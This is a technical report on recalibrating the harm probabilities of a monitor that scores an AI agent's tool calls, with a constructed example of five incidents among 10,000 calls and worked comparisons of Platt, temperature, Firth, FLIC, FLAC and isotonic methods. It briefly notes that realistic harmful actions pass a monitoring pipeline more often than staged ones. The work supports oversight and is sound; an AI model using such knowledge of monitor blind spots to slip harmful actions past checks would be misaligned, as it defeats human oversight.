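# Recalibrating AI harm probabilities from a handful of labelled deployment incidents

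## What recalibration does, and the example used throughout

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to do things like run shell commands, edit files, send messages and query databases. Some of these actions can do damage, so developers often add a monitor, a second model or classifier that scores how likely each action is to be harmful. They use the score to decide whether the action runs, waits for human review or is blocked. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar system, a classifier that gives a yes-or-no verdict on a coding agent's riskier tool calls before they run.

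A monitor's raw score may look like a probability but be badly wrong as one. Recalibration corrects this by fitting a function from raw score to probability, called the recalibration map, on actions that a reviewer has already labelled. The map then converts every new score to a probability, without changing the monitor itself. In this report, an incident is an action in real use that a reviewer has labelled harmful, and a benign call is one labelled harmless.

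Developers usually fit the map on test data, where harmful actions are plentiful because someone deliberately included them. Harm is far rarer in deployment, and careful review of thousands of actions may turn up only a handful of incidents. Those incidents are the most relevant evidence about the monitor in real use, but there are very few of them to fit the map on.

### Scores, log-odds and calibration

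Monitor scores are easiest to handle as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has log-odds of 1, 12% has −2 and 0.25% has −6. Each added unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The scale spreads out small probabilities, where nearly all of an agent's actions lie. For example, 1% and 0.1% differ by less than one percentage point but by 2.3 units of log-odds.

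A monitor is calibrated when its stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies. As Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and colleagues (2024), in *From Uncertainty to Precision*, write the condition for any yes-or-no event, with their example of loan defaults in mind,

P( event | stated probability = p ) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

If probabilities are calibrated, about 80% of the loans given an 80% chance of default should default, and about 2% of the actions given a 2% chance of harm should prove harmful. Calibration is separate from ranking. A monitor can rank nearly every harmful action above nearly every benign one and still give probabilities thirty times too high. Conversely, a monitor that gives every action the same probability, equal to the overall share of harmful actions, is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling actions apart.

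Calibration can be checked only on groups of actions, not on a single one. *Classifier calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2023) reprints a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts into probability bands. Rain followed eight of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so the forecasts in that band were a little low. The two highest bands, from 80% upwards, contain only one forecast each. It rained both times, so the table lists 100% for both. At the top of a monitor's range, the observed rate is likewise based on very few cases.

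Calibration is useful in practice because it makes thresholds simple to set. Silva Filho and colleagues give the standard rule, which is to act when the probability exceeds the loss from a false alarm divided by the combined loss from one false alarm and one miss. If letting a harmful action through is 99 times as bad as a needless block, the threshold is 1%. The rule works only if about 1% of the actions assigned a 1% probability of harm are in fact harmful.

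### Why probabilities tuned on tests run high

The base rate is the share of agent actions in a given setting that are harmful. A probability of harm depends on the base rate as well as on the action. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an action is harmful, given its score, equal the prior odds (the odds before seeing the score) multiplied by how many times more common that score is among harmful actions than among benign ones. Tuning on test data builds the test set's base rate into the prior odds.

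Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, work through the case of a medical study that recruits half its subjects from the sick and half from the healthy. A model trained on those subjects gives probabilities that are right for a population in which half the people are ill. Their correction reweights each class by the ratio of its new share to its old one. For two classes on the log-odds scale, it reduces to a constant shift:

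new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(odds of harm in deployment) − ln(odds of harm in the test set)

Suppose that half the actions in a monitor's test set were harmful, but only 5 in 10,000 are harmful in deployment. The odds of harm fall from 1 to 1/1,999, which is a shift of −7.6 in log-odds. An action the monitor put at 99% is then about 5% likely to be harmful, and one it put at 73% drops to 0.14%.

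Saerens and colleagues state that the formula holds only if the distribution of observations within each class is the same in both settings, so that only the class proportions differ. Calibration on test data relies on a stricter assumption. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made recalibration routine for neural networks, assumes that training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution. A test set deliberately stocked with harmful actions violates that assumption.

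### Three maps

Most recalibration in practice uses one of three maps. In the formulas below, z is the monitor's score in log-odds and q is the recalibrated probability.

**Platt scaling** draws a straight line on the log-odds scale:

ln( q / (1 − q) ) = a + b·z

The intercept a moves every score up or down by the same amount, and the slope b spreads the scores apart or squeezes them together. This is ordinary logistic regression with the score as its only input, usually fitted by choosing the a and b that make the observed labels most probable. John Platt proposed it for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier whose raw outputs are distances rather than probabilities. For a monitor that already gives probabilities, Leathart, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Probability Calibration Trees*, convert them to log-odds first, because logistic regression assumes a straight-line relation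 between its input and the log-odds of its output. The conversion also allows the fit to leave every score unchanged, with a = 0 and b = 1, if no correction is needed. Platt scaling applied directly to probabilities cannot leave them all unchanged, and Silva Filho and colleagues warn that it will worsen the calibration of a classifier that was already calibrated.

**Temperature scaling** has a single number, the temperature T, by which it divides every score:

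ln( q / (1 − q) ) = z / T, with T greater than 0

Guo and colleagues introduced the name "temperature scaling" for what they call a single-parameter variant of Platt scaling, with a slope of 1/T and an intercept fixed at zero. A temperature above 1 pulls all probabilities towards 50%, and one below 1 pushes them towards 0 or 1. The idea is decades older than the name. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces it to the statistician David Cox, who used the slope to test calibration in 1958. Calibrated probabilities would give a fitted slope of 1. A slope above 1 means the stated probabilities are too close together, and a slope between 0 and 1 means they are too spread out.

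**Isotonic regression** drops the straight line and asks only that the probability never fall as the score rises. Among all such functions f it takes the one with the smallest squared error on the labelled data:

minimise Σ ( f(zᵢ) − yᵢ )², with f non-decreasing

where yᵢ is 1 for an incident and 0 for a benign call. The solution is a staircase, and the height of each step is the share of incidents among the calls on it. The standard algorithm sorts the calls by score and merges neighbouring groups wherever a lower-scoring group has the higher share. Take four calls, in rising order of score, with labels 0, 1, 0, 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so they merge into a step at one half, and the finished staircase reads 0, ½, ½, 1. Only the order of the scores matters to the height of the steps; the distances between them play no part. The steps at the ends can come out at exactly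 0 or exactly 1, as they do here, and Silva Filho and colleagues note that practitioners commonly clip them to values just inside those limits.

### The constructed example

Real data sets with full counts of both calls and incidents are hard to find. Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 real tool calls and on 52 harmful actions that it had gathered separately, so the ratio of the two is not a base rate. The data set below is invented to show the arithmetic.

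A reviewer has labelled 10,000 tool calls from one deployment. The 9,995 benign calls have log-odds scores that are roughly normally distributed, with mean −6 and standard deviation 2. The other five calls are incidents, with log-odds scores of −5, −3, −2, −1 and 1.

| Incident's score | Raw score read as a probability | Benign calls that score higher (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | 3,100 |
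| −3 | 4.7% | 670 |
| −2 | 12% | 230 |
| −1 | 27% | 60 |
| 1 | 73% | 2 |

The ranking is decent, since an incident outscores about 92% of the benign calls on average. However, any threshold low enough to catch the incident at −5 would flag more calls than a human team could review.

The raw probabilities are much too high overall. If they were right, their sum over all 10,000 calls would be the expected number of incidents. That sum is about 140, but only five incidents occurred. More than 130 of the 140 come from benign calls with scores below zero, each with a probability under 50% and most with a far smaller one. A developer who took the raw probabilities at face value and applied the 1% threshold from the cost rule above would block about 2,400 of the 10,000 calls to stop four incidents.

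The example was chosen to suit the straight-line maps. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that the form of Platt scaling follows from first principles if the scores within each class are normally distributed with the same variance. The five incident scores average −2 and have a standard deviation of 2, the same as the benign scores. In theory, the slope for such data is the distance between the two means divided by the variance, 4/4 = 1, so the correction needed is almost entirely a downward shift. If both classes were normally distributed, the scores would be calibrated for a setting where about 1.8% of calls were harmful, 36 times the share here. We would expect this pattern from a monitor tuned on a test set with a larger share of harmful calls than its deployment. Because the shape of the data is ideal for these maps, any difficulty in this example comes from having only five incidents.

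### The overall rate, from five incidents

The observed base rate is 5 in 10,000. Before fitting any map, we can check how precisely five incidents let us estimate the true rate. If incidents arise independently and each call has a small chance of causing one, the number of incidents follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, and we can calculate an exact 95% interval for its mean. Notes from McGill University (2015) define the lower limit as the mean at which a count of five or more has a probability of 2.5%, and the upper limit as the mean at which a count of five or fewer has that same probability.

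McMaster University's *Confidence Intervals for the Mean of a Poisson Distribution* gives limits of 1.62 and 11.67 for a count of five. The true rate in the example could therefore be anything from about 1.6 to about 11.7 incidents per 10,000 calls, a sevenfold range, or about two units of log-odds. The exact method is cautious because its intervals contain the true mean more than 95% of the time. A less cautious method in the same document raises the lower limit to 2.1 but leaves the upper one at 11.7, so changing the formula narrows the range only slightly.

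The expected count of 140 is far above the interval, so the raw probabilities are too high overall. The factor could be anywhere from 12 to more than 85.

More benign calls would not narrow this range. Five incidents in 100,000 calls would give a rate ten times lower, with the same sevenfold range around it. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, warn that logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of events that are dozens to thousands of times less frequent than non-events. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, attributes this problem to the small number of events rather than their rarity itself. He compares three samples in which 2% of cases are events: 20 events in 1,000 cases is a problem, 200 in 10,000 may not be, and 2,000 in 100,000 is safe. Five incidents is well below even the 20 events that he considers a problem.

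Even the sevenfold range is probably too narrow for agents. One confused session can produce several harmful calls in a row, so five incidents from two sessions provide less information than five from five separate sessions. The range also doesn't account for incidents the reviewer may have missed.

### Level and slope

A recalibration map has to get right both how common harm is (the level) and how fast its probability rises with the score (the slope). We estimate the level from the number of incidents, here five, and the slope from where their scores fall among the benign ones. If the same five calls had scored −7, −6.5, −6, −5.5 and −5, the interval for the base rate would be the same, but the scores would give no evidence that the monitor can separate harm from routine work, and the right slope would be close to zero.

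Platt scaling has two parameters, so its best fit can meet two conditions: the recalibrated probabilities add up to the number of incidents, here 5, and the probabilities multiplied by their scores add up to the sum of the incident scores, here −10. Isotonic regression always meets the first condition, because each step equals the share of incidents on it. Temperature scaling has only one parameter, T, and meets only the second condition, so its probabilities need not add up to 5. It also leaves a score of 0 at 50% for every T, and it cannot bring the call that scored 1 below 50%.

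Either quantity might in principle come from a source other than the incidents. Saerens and colleagues estimate the level from unlabelled data, by finding the base rate that best explains the spread of scores in the new setting. They tested the method with a small neural network trained on equal numbers of examples from two artificial classes. When one class made up 10% of the new samples, the method estimated 14.7% on average over ten runs, and an older method estimated 18.1%. Such an estimate may be useful for a disease that affects a tenth of the population. At a rate of 5 in 10,000, an error one hundredth as large would be about the size of the rate itself.

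The slope could come from the test data if harmful actions score similarly in deployment and in the test, but there is some reason to doubt that they do. Anthropic's full pipeline let through 17% of its real harmful actions, against 5.7% of a synthetic set. The comparison is loose because the two sets contain different kinds of harm. But if real incidents do resemble ordinary work more than staged ones do, a slope taken from tests will be too steep, and the probabilities for the highest scores will be too high.

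## Platt and temperature scaling with fewer than ten incidents

### The Platt fit, worked by hand

The best Platt fit satisfies the two equations already given, one for the sum of the probabilities and one for the sum of each probability times its score. Software solves them iteratively. When harm is rare, an approximation lets us solve them by hand and see which features of the data matter.

The approximation is that a small probability q is almost equal to its odds, q/(1 − q). A probability of 1%, for example, has odds of 1.01%. Platt scaling sets the odds to e^(a + b·z), so for nearly every call

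q ≈ e^(a + b·z)

We can put this into both conditions and sum over the benign calls only, since the incidents are five calls in 10,000. Dividing the second condition by the first removes the intercept:

Σ z·e^(b·z) / Σ e^(b·z) = mean incident score

The left side is a weighted average of the benign scores. With b = 0, every call has the same weight and the average is −6. As b increases, the high-scoring benign calls gain weight and the average rises. The fitted slope is the value of b at which the average reaches −2, the mean score of the five incidents. Owen (2007), in *Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, proved that logistic regression approaches this condition as the number of negative examples grows without bound and the positives stay fixed.

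For normally distributed benign scores, the weighting shifts the mean by b times the variance and leaves the variance alone. The slope follows directly:

b = (mean incident score − mean benign score) / benign variance = (−2 + 6) / 4 = 1

The first condition then gives the intercept. With b = 1, the average of e^(b·z) over the benign scores is e^(−6 + 2) = e^(−4), and the 9,995 benign probabilities have to add up to about 5:

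9,995 · e^a · e^(−4) = 5, so a = ln(5/9,995) + 4 ≈ −3.6

The correction therefore consists only of subtracting 3.6 from every score. A score of 2 corresponds to a raw probability of 88%, but its recalibrated log-odds are −1.6, or about 17%. The 1% threshold from the cost rule now falls at a score of about −1. Only about 60 benign calls score above this threshold, whereas using the raw probabilities would have blocked about 2,400 calls. However, three of the five incidents now fall below the threshold, and a fourth is right on it.

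The approximation is weakest at the top of the range, where odds of 20% correspond to a probability of 17%. Solving the exact equations raises the slope by a percent or two and changes the probability at a score of 2 by at most about one percentage point. Owen checked the formula on a single positive example with negatives drawn from a standard normal distribution, a case where the formula gives a slope of 1. The fitted slope was 1.57 with ten negatives, 1.07 with 100 and 1.002 with 10,000.

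Unlike the equal-variance argument for the same slope, Owen's result assumes normality only for the benign scores and depends on the incidents only through their mean. Five incidents that all scored −2 would give the same line as five spread from −5 to 1 with the same mean. Owen tested this on 29,812 chemical compounds by replacing the 608 active ones with a single point at their average. The largest change in any of the six slopes was well within its standard error. The intercept fell by 6.4, the natural logarithm of 608, because the data now had one positive instead of 608. Goldman and Zhang (2022), in *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression*, found that the slope's remaining random variation in large samples also depends on the positives only through their mean.

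This result does not hold when benign scores have a heavy upper tail. Owen repeated the single-positive test with negatives from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values far more often than a normal one. The fitted slope fell from 0.12 with ten negatives to 0.001, almost flat, with 1,000. Real benign scores will not be that extreme, but a monitor that occasionally gives a very high score to routine work, such as deleting a temporary directory, will have a lower fitted slope than the formula for normally distributed scores gives.

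### Separation

The equations have no finite solution if every incident scores above every benign call. To see why, pick a cut-off c in the gap between the two groups and write the line as

log-odds = b · (z − c)

Raising b pushes the predicted probability of every benign call towards 0 and that of every incident towards 1. This makes the observed labels more probable, so the fit keeps improving as b grows and no finite b is best. Statisticians call this case complete separation. If the two groups overlap only at a single tied score, the separation is quasi-complete and the best slope is still infinite. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, cite the classical result that an estimate is infinite if and only if the data are separated in one of these two ways.

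The constructed example is far from separation, since about 3,100 benign calls score higher than its lowest-scoring incident. Separation is a real risk when the developer fits a map to a small slice of the data. Suppose one tool accounts for 200 benign calls and one incident. If the benign scores follow the same distribution as before, the highest will typically be about −0.5, so an incident with a score of 1 would separate the data. The map for that tool would then give 0% to everything below the gap and 100% to everything above it.

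Software may not report the problem. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a logistic model of team strength to 262 NBA games from the start of the 2014–15 season, by which point the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. The correct estimate for the 76ers is minus infinity, but the standard routine in R returned −19.24 with a standard error of 845 and gave no warning. A significance test on those numbers gives no evidence that the 76ers were weaker than the San Antonio Spurs, who had won 13 of their 17 games. A developer who refits a monitor automatically each week could deploy a similarly spurious finite estimate without noticing.

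Some overlap between positive and negative scores is enough for a finite slope, but the slope can still be unreasonably steep. In another of Owen's examples, the negatives lie evenly between 0 and 1, with one positive at 0.5 and one at 2. The positive at 0.5 prevents separation, but the positives average 1.25, which no weighted average of the negatives can reach. The fitted slope rises from 2.9 with ten negatives to 9.5 with 100,000, so labelling more benign calls makes the problem worse. This could happen with a monitor whose benign scores have a hard ceiling.

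### Platt's softened labels

John Platt's original method already contains a safeguard. Before fitting, it replaces the labels 1 and 0 with slightly less extreme values. For k incidents and n benign calls:

label of an incident = (k + 1)/(k + 2)
label of a benign call = 1/(n + 2)

Leathart and colleagues trace these values to Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over the labels. The fit uses the softened labels in place of the true ones. Lin, Lin and Weng, in *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, proved that a finite best fit always exists, even when the scores separate the two classes perfectly. Because every softened label is strictly between 0 and 1, a line that pushes any prediction to 0 or 1 incurs an infinite penalty.

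With five incidents and 9,995 benign calls, each incident has a label of 6/7 and each benign call has a label of 1/9,997. The incident labels add up to 30/7, or about 4.29 events, and the benign labels add up to almost exactly one more. The total is about 5.29, which is 2/7 more than the true count, so the average probability is about 6% too high.

The slope changes more. Nearly a fifth of the positive weight (1 out of 5.29) now falls on ordinary benign scores, which average −6. This lowers the mean score of the positive weight from −2 to −2.76, and the slope from 1 to 3.24/4 = 0.81. The intercept becomes −4.0. At a score of 2, the recalibrated probability is 8.5%, half of what the plain labels give.

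The benign labels add up to about one event however many benign calls there are, so the distortion depends almost entirely on the number of incidents. For normal benign scores and a large n, the arithmetic gives:

| Incidents | Share of positive weight at benign scores | Slope, as a multiple of the plain fit | Excess in the average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.40 | 67% |
| 3 | 29% | 0.71 | 13% |
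| 5 | 19% | 0.81 | 6% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 2% |
| 50 | 2% | 0.98 | 0.1% |

Platt was calibrating support vector machines, usually with hundreds of examples of each class, and with that many examples the softening has no noticeable effect. With five incidents, it introduces a strong assumption that a fifth of all harm looks like routine work to the monitor. That may be true of some monitors, but the developer should know that the formula assumes it.

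Many developers won't know whether their software softens the labels. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, note that implementations often omit the softening, and they omit it themselves. Lin and colleagues found a different problem in Platt's own published code, which computes the quality of the fit from only the last label it assigned instead of from all of them. Such details hardly matter with thousands of examples, but with fewer than ten incidents, two programs that are both described as doing Platt scaling can return 17% and 8.5% for the same call.

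### Firth's penalty

The statistician David Firth proposed another way to keep the slope finite, in 1993. His method leaves the labels alone and adds a term to the quantity that the fit maximises. For a straight-line map the penalised version is

log-likelihood + ½ · ln D, where D = (Σ w)(Σ w·z²) − (Σ w·z)² and w = q(1 − q)

D measures how much information the data hold about the two parameters, and a call contributes most to it when its probability q is one half. As the slope goes to infinity, every q approaches 0 or 1, every w approaches 0, and ln D falls to minus infinity. The penalty therefore eventually outweighs any gain in fit from making the line steeper. Practitioners had long observed that the method gave finite estimates on separated data, and Kosmidis and Firth proved that it always does, as long as the scores are not all identical. They also proved that D is largest when a and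 b are both zero, which puts every call at 50%, so the penalty pulls the fitted probabilities toward that value.

A pull towards 50% is awkward when the true rate is 0.05%. Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, explain its size by rewriting the penalty as extra data. Firth's fit is the same as an ordinary fit in which each call brings along two pseudo-observations with the same score, one labelled harmful and one benign. Each has a weight of half the call's leverage, a standard measure of how strongly a single point influences the fit. The leverages always add up to the number of fitted parameters, which for Platt scaling is two. Firth's penalty therefore adds one harmful and one benign pseudo-observation in total, and the average probability in the enlarged data is

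(k + 1)/(N + 2)

where N is the number of real calls. For the example this is 6/10,002 instead of 5/10,000, or 20% too high. Puhr and colleagues call the formula a very rough guide to the average over the real calls alone. In this case it is close, since the fitted probabilities of the 10,000 calls add up to about 5.9. With 500 incidents, the same extra event would raise the average by 0.2%.

The penalty hardly changes the slope in the example, because the extra harmful weight, though spread over many calls, has an average score close to −2, the same as that of the real incidents. The extra weight raises the whole line, so a score of 2 moves from 17% to about 19%. The penalty is mainly useful as protection against separation, but it makes the probabilities too high everywhere.

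When the data are separated, Firth's method gives a usable slope, but much of its value comes from the penalty. *To tune or not to tune* (Šinkovec, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with 100 people in two groups. None of the 20 people in the first group has the event, and nine of the 80 in the second do. Ordinary logistic regression has no finite slope here, while Firth's method gives 1.7. In a second data set, one person in the first group also has the event, and Firth's slope drops to 0.55. With two groups, the method is equivalent to adding half a case to each of the four cells of the group-by-event table, so the value of 1.7 depends on counting zero events as half an event.

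Šinkovec and colleagues also tried ridge regression, which penalises the square of the slope, and used cross-validation to set the strength of the penalty. On the separated data, cross-validation selected the weakest penalty available, and the fit produced no meaningful slope. On the second data set, it selected the strongest, and the slope was 0.06. Fixing the strength beforehand, which amounts to a prior on the slope, gave slopes of 1.54 and 0.65 respectively.

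### Correcting the average: FLIC and FLAC

Puhr and colleagues proposed two modifications of Firth's method that keep its protection against separation and make the predicted probabilities add up to the observed number of events again.

The first is Firth-type logistic regression with intercept correction, or FLIC. For a monitor it works as follows:

1. Fit the line with Firth's penalty and keep its slope b.
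2. Compute b·z for every call, leaving out the intercept.
3. Fit a new intercept c, with no penalty, in the model log-odds = c + b·z, where b·z is fixed.
4. Use c and b as the recalibration map.

Step 3 estimates only the intercept and keeps the slope from Firth's method. The best-fitting intercept makes the predicted probabilities add up to the number of incidents.

The second is Firth-type logistic regression with added covariate, or FLAC. It keeps the pseudo-observations but marks them, so that they can no longer affect the overall level:

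1. Fit the line with Firth's penalty and record the leverage h of each call.
2. Build an enlarged data set with three copies of every call: the original with weight 1, a copy with the same label and weight h/2, and a copy with the opposite label and weight h/2.
3. Add a marker that is 0 for originals and 1 for both kinds of copy.
4. Run an ordinary, unpenalised fit on the enlarged data, with the score and the marker as inputs. For new calls, set the marker to 0.

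The marker gives the copies their own intercept, so the originals' probabilities add up to the number of incidents. Without it, step 4 would reproduce Firth's fit. The originals and the copies still share one slope. Harmful and benign labels are equally common among the copies at every score, which is evidence for a slope of zero, so FLAC tends to give a flatter line than FLIC.

Puhr and colleagues illustrate the methods on a table of 105 people. The event occurs in five of the 100 people without a risk factor and in one of the five with it.

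| Fit | Without risk factor | With risk factor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 5% | 20% | 5.71% |
| Firth | 5.44% | 25% | 6.38% |
| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.82% | 5.71% |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.83% | 5.71% |

Firth's average predicted probability is 11.6% too high. FLIC and FLAC both correct the average but give different predictions for the small group, which has one event among five people. The odds ratio between the groups rises from 4.75 in the raw table to 5.8 under Firth and FLIC, but falls to 3.7 under FLAC. Kosmidis and Firth point out that Firth's penalty usually, but not always, makes coefficients smaller.

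Applied to the constructed example, the methods give the following values, worked out with the same normal approximation as above and rounded:

| Fit | Slope | Probability at −2 | Probability at 2 | Sum over all calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt, plain labels | 1.0 | 0.37% | 17% | 5 |
| Platt, softened labels | 0.8 | 0.36% | 8.5% | 5.3 |
| Firth | 1.0 | 0.44% | 19% | 5.9 |
| FLIC | 1.0 | 0.37% | 17% | 5 |
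| FLAC | 0.9 | 0.36% | 12% | 5 |

At a score of −2, the average of the incidents, all the methods give similar probabilities. At 2, where there are no incidents and hardly any benign calls, the highest estimate is more than twice the lowest, even though every fit used the same labels. The number of incidents and their mean score constrain the fitted line near −2, but the probability at higher scores depends on the slope. FLIC returns almost exactly the plain Platt fit, so for data like these it protects against separation with no drawback. I would choose it over Firth's method alone for any monitor whose probabilities are compared with a threshold.

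Elgmati and colleagues weaken the penalty by replacing the factor of ½ with 0.1, which for Platt scaling adds a fifth of an event instead of a whole one. The slope still stays finite, because Kosmidis and Firth's proof covers any positive factor. For rare events, King and Zeng recommend an estimator that averages each prediction over the uncertainty in the coefficients. Puhr and colleagues show that its average prediction is too high by exactly twice as much as Firth's, which would be almost 40% in the example. King and Zeng knew about this bias and accepted it in return for a smaller typical error in the individual predictions.

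### Why temperature scaling fails at low base rates

Temperature scaling multiplies every score by the same positive number, 1/T. The example needs every score lowered by 3.6. Multiplication can imitate that at one score at a time, but the multiplier differs from score to score:

| Score | Raw probability | Platt fit | Multiplier needed to match Platt | Best temperature fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
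| −6 | 0.25% | 0.007% | 1.6 | 0.0001% |
| −2 | 12% | 0.37% | 2.8 | 1.0% |
| −1 | 27% | 1.0% | 4.6 | 9% |
| 1 | 73% | 6.9% | −2.6 | 91% |
| 2 | 88% | 17% | −0.8 | 99% |

Temperature scaling multiplies every score by the same positive number, so no score changes sign and no call crosses the 50% mark. This is an advantage for the image classifiers that Guo and colleagues studied, because the predicted class never changes and accuracy is unaffected. For this monitor, it means that a call with a score of 2 keeps a harm probability above 50%, however many benign calls the reviewer labels.

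The best-fitting temperature in the example is about 0.44, which multiplies every score by 2.3. The data contain thousands of benign calls with scores well below zero, and temperature scaling can lower their probabilities only by stretching the whole scale. This also raises every probability above 50%. A call with a score of 2 goes from 88% to 99%, whereas Platt scaling gives it 17%. Typical benign calls get probabilities about 60 times lower than under Platt scaling. The expected number of incidents across all calls falls from 140 to about 29, which is still well above the five that occurred. A developer who looked only at the average error across all calls would see an improvement, because nearly all the calls have low scores.

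Temperature scaling has a good reputation because Guo and colleagues found that it beat more flexible methods on their image data sets. Their networks were overconfident, but the class proportions were right because the data for fitting and testing came from the same distribution. But *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019), which studies changed class proportions, reports that temperature scaling alone often left the class probabilities systematically too high or too low, and proposes adding a constant for each class. With two classes, the corrected method is Platt scaling. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) repeats the finding and describes temperature scaling as unsuitable for adapting to a new base rate.

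With 5,000 incidents in ten million calls and the same two score distributions, the fitted temperature would be much the same and equally wrong, so the failure does not come from having too few incidents. Having few incidents only makes the failure harder to notice, since the reviewer may not yet have seen enough high-scoring calls to find that 99% is far too high.

### Moving only the intercept

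If the main problem is a changed base rate, the obvious one-parameter map is a shift:

log-odds = z + a

The only condition is that the probabilities add up to the number of incidents. In the example, this condition gives a = −3.6, the same map as Platt scaling, because the example was built with a slope of 1.

Sometimes the shift can be calculated exactly, without any incidents. Phelps and colleagues consider models trained on all the positive examples and a random fraction of the negatives, a common way to make a huge data set manageable. If a model fits the thinned data perfectly, the right correction is to add the logarithm of that fraction to every log-odds score. For example, if the developer kept one negative in 100, the shift is −4.6. This rarely works for a monitor's test set, because people wrote or selected its harmful actions on purpose. Without a sampling fraction, the developer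 has to estimate the shift from the incidents.

The intercept-only update is more robust than the other methods. It gives a finite estimate once there is one incident and one benign call, even if the monitor's scores perfectly separate incidents from benign calls. With five incidents, the shift is still uncertain by about two units, but the update adds no uncertainty about the slope because the developer has assumed that the monitor's slope is right.

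That assumption can fail. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) uses a shift of this kind to adapt to new class proportions, but warns that it is not guaranteed to outperform simpler alternatives such as temperature scaling. In one set of image experiments, the paper also fits the scaling, because the model's probabilities were miscalibrated even when the class proportions had not changed.

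The same weakness appears in the earlier variant of the constructed example, where the five incidents score between −7 and −5, like ordinary benign calls. The intercept-only update depends on the number of incidents but not on their scores, so it would still subtract 3.6 and give 17% to a call with a score of 2. Platt scaling would fit a slope of zero and give every call the base rate of 0.05%.

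## Isotonic regression with fewer than ten incidents

Isotonic regression fits a step function rather than a straight line, so the height of each step depends on the labelled calls in that part of the range. With five incidents, each part of the range contains at most one.

### Pooling adjacent violators

The merging algorithm introduced earlier is called pool-adjacent-violators. In *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012), it starts with each distinct score in its own cell. It then merges violators, which are neighbouring cells whose heights are in the wrong order, one pair at a time until none remain.

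In the example, every cell starts with a height of 0 or 1. The incident at −5 has height 1 and the benign call just above it has height 0, so they merge into a cell of height 1/2. The next benign call lowers the height to 1/3, the one after that to 1/4, and so on up to the incident at −3. By then the cell contains one incident and about 2,416 benign calls, so its height is about 1/2,417. Each of the other incidents merges with the benign calls above it in the same way. The benign calls below −5 stay at 0 because there is no incident below them to merge with.

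| Scores | Incidents | Benign calls (approx.) | Step height | Platt fit over the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below −5 | 0 | 6,911 | 0 | below 0.02% |
| −5 to −3 | 1 | 2,416 | 0.04% | 0.02% to 0.14% |
| −3 to −2 | 1 | 441 | 0.23% | 0.14% to 0.37% |
| −2 to −1 | 1 | 165 | 0.6% | 0.37% to 1.0% |
| −1 to 1 | 1 | 60 | 1.6% | 1.0% to 6.9% |
| 1 and above | 1 | 2 | 33% | 6.9% and above |

The heights already rise from left to right, so the algorithm stops here. If the second incident had scored −4.5 instead of −3, the step starting at −5 would have had a height of 0.12% and the next one 0.05%. The algorithm would then have merged them into a single step at 0.07%, based on two incidents.

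In the middle of the range, the staircase agrees well with the Platt fit, but the height of each step there comes from a single incident. The exact Poisson method used earlier for the base rate gives limits of 0.025 and 5.6 for a count of one, so the 0.6% step is compatible with anything from 0.015% to 3.4%. Even that range is too narrow, because it ignores that the algorithm set the step boundaries based on where the incidents fell.

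Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026), in *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, prove that a staircase fitted to n yes-or-no labels can have at most about 0.88·n^(2/3) steps, or roughly 400 for 10,000 calls. With only k incidents, the limit is much lower, at k + 1 steps however many benign calls there are, because every step above zero needs at least one incident. The example has six steps, the most that five incidents allow.

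Rossellini and colleagues use their limit to prove a guarantee that holds for any distribution of scores and labels. They bound the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated probability and the true frequency among calls given that probability. For isotonic regression, this error shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/6)·√(ln n). No such assumption-free guarantee is possible for Platt scaling. But at 10,000 calls, the isotonic bound is about 0.65 before multiplying by a constant. Giving every call a probability of zero would produce an average error of only 0.0005 at this base rate, so the guarantee doesn't help here.

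Switching from squared error to log loss does not change the fitted staircase either. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (2023) cites a classical result that the same staircase minimises a family of error measures, including these two.

### Zero probability for most of the traffic

About 69% of the calls in the example score below −5, and isotonic regression gives all of them a probability of exactly zero. The cost rule then lets these calls run no matter how bad a miss would be, because zero is below every positive threshold. Further evidence can't raise the probability. If a second monitor flags the same call, Bayes' rule multiplies prior odds of zero by some factor, and the result is still zero. The Platt fit gives about 0.3 expected incidents per 10,000 calls in this region.

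The chance that the next incident lands there has a simple formula. Suppose that the next incident and the k already seen are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the k + 1 scores is equally likely, and that no two scores are tied. Each of them then has the same chance of being the lowest, so

P( next incident scores below all k earlier ones ) = 1/(k + 1)

The rank of a new exchangeable score is uniform, so with n labelled incidents the new score has a 1/(n + 1) chance of taking any given rank, whatever the shape of the score distribution. That chance is one in two with one incident, one in six with five, and still one in ten with nine. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) use the uniform rank to build tests for outliers in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*.

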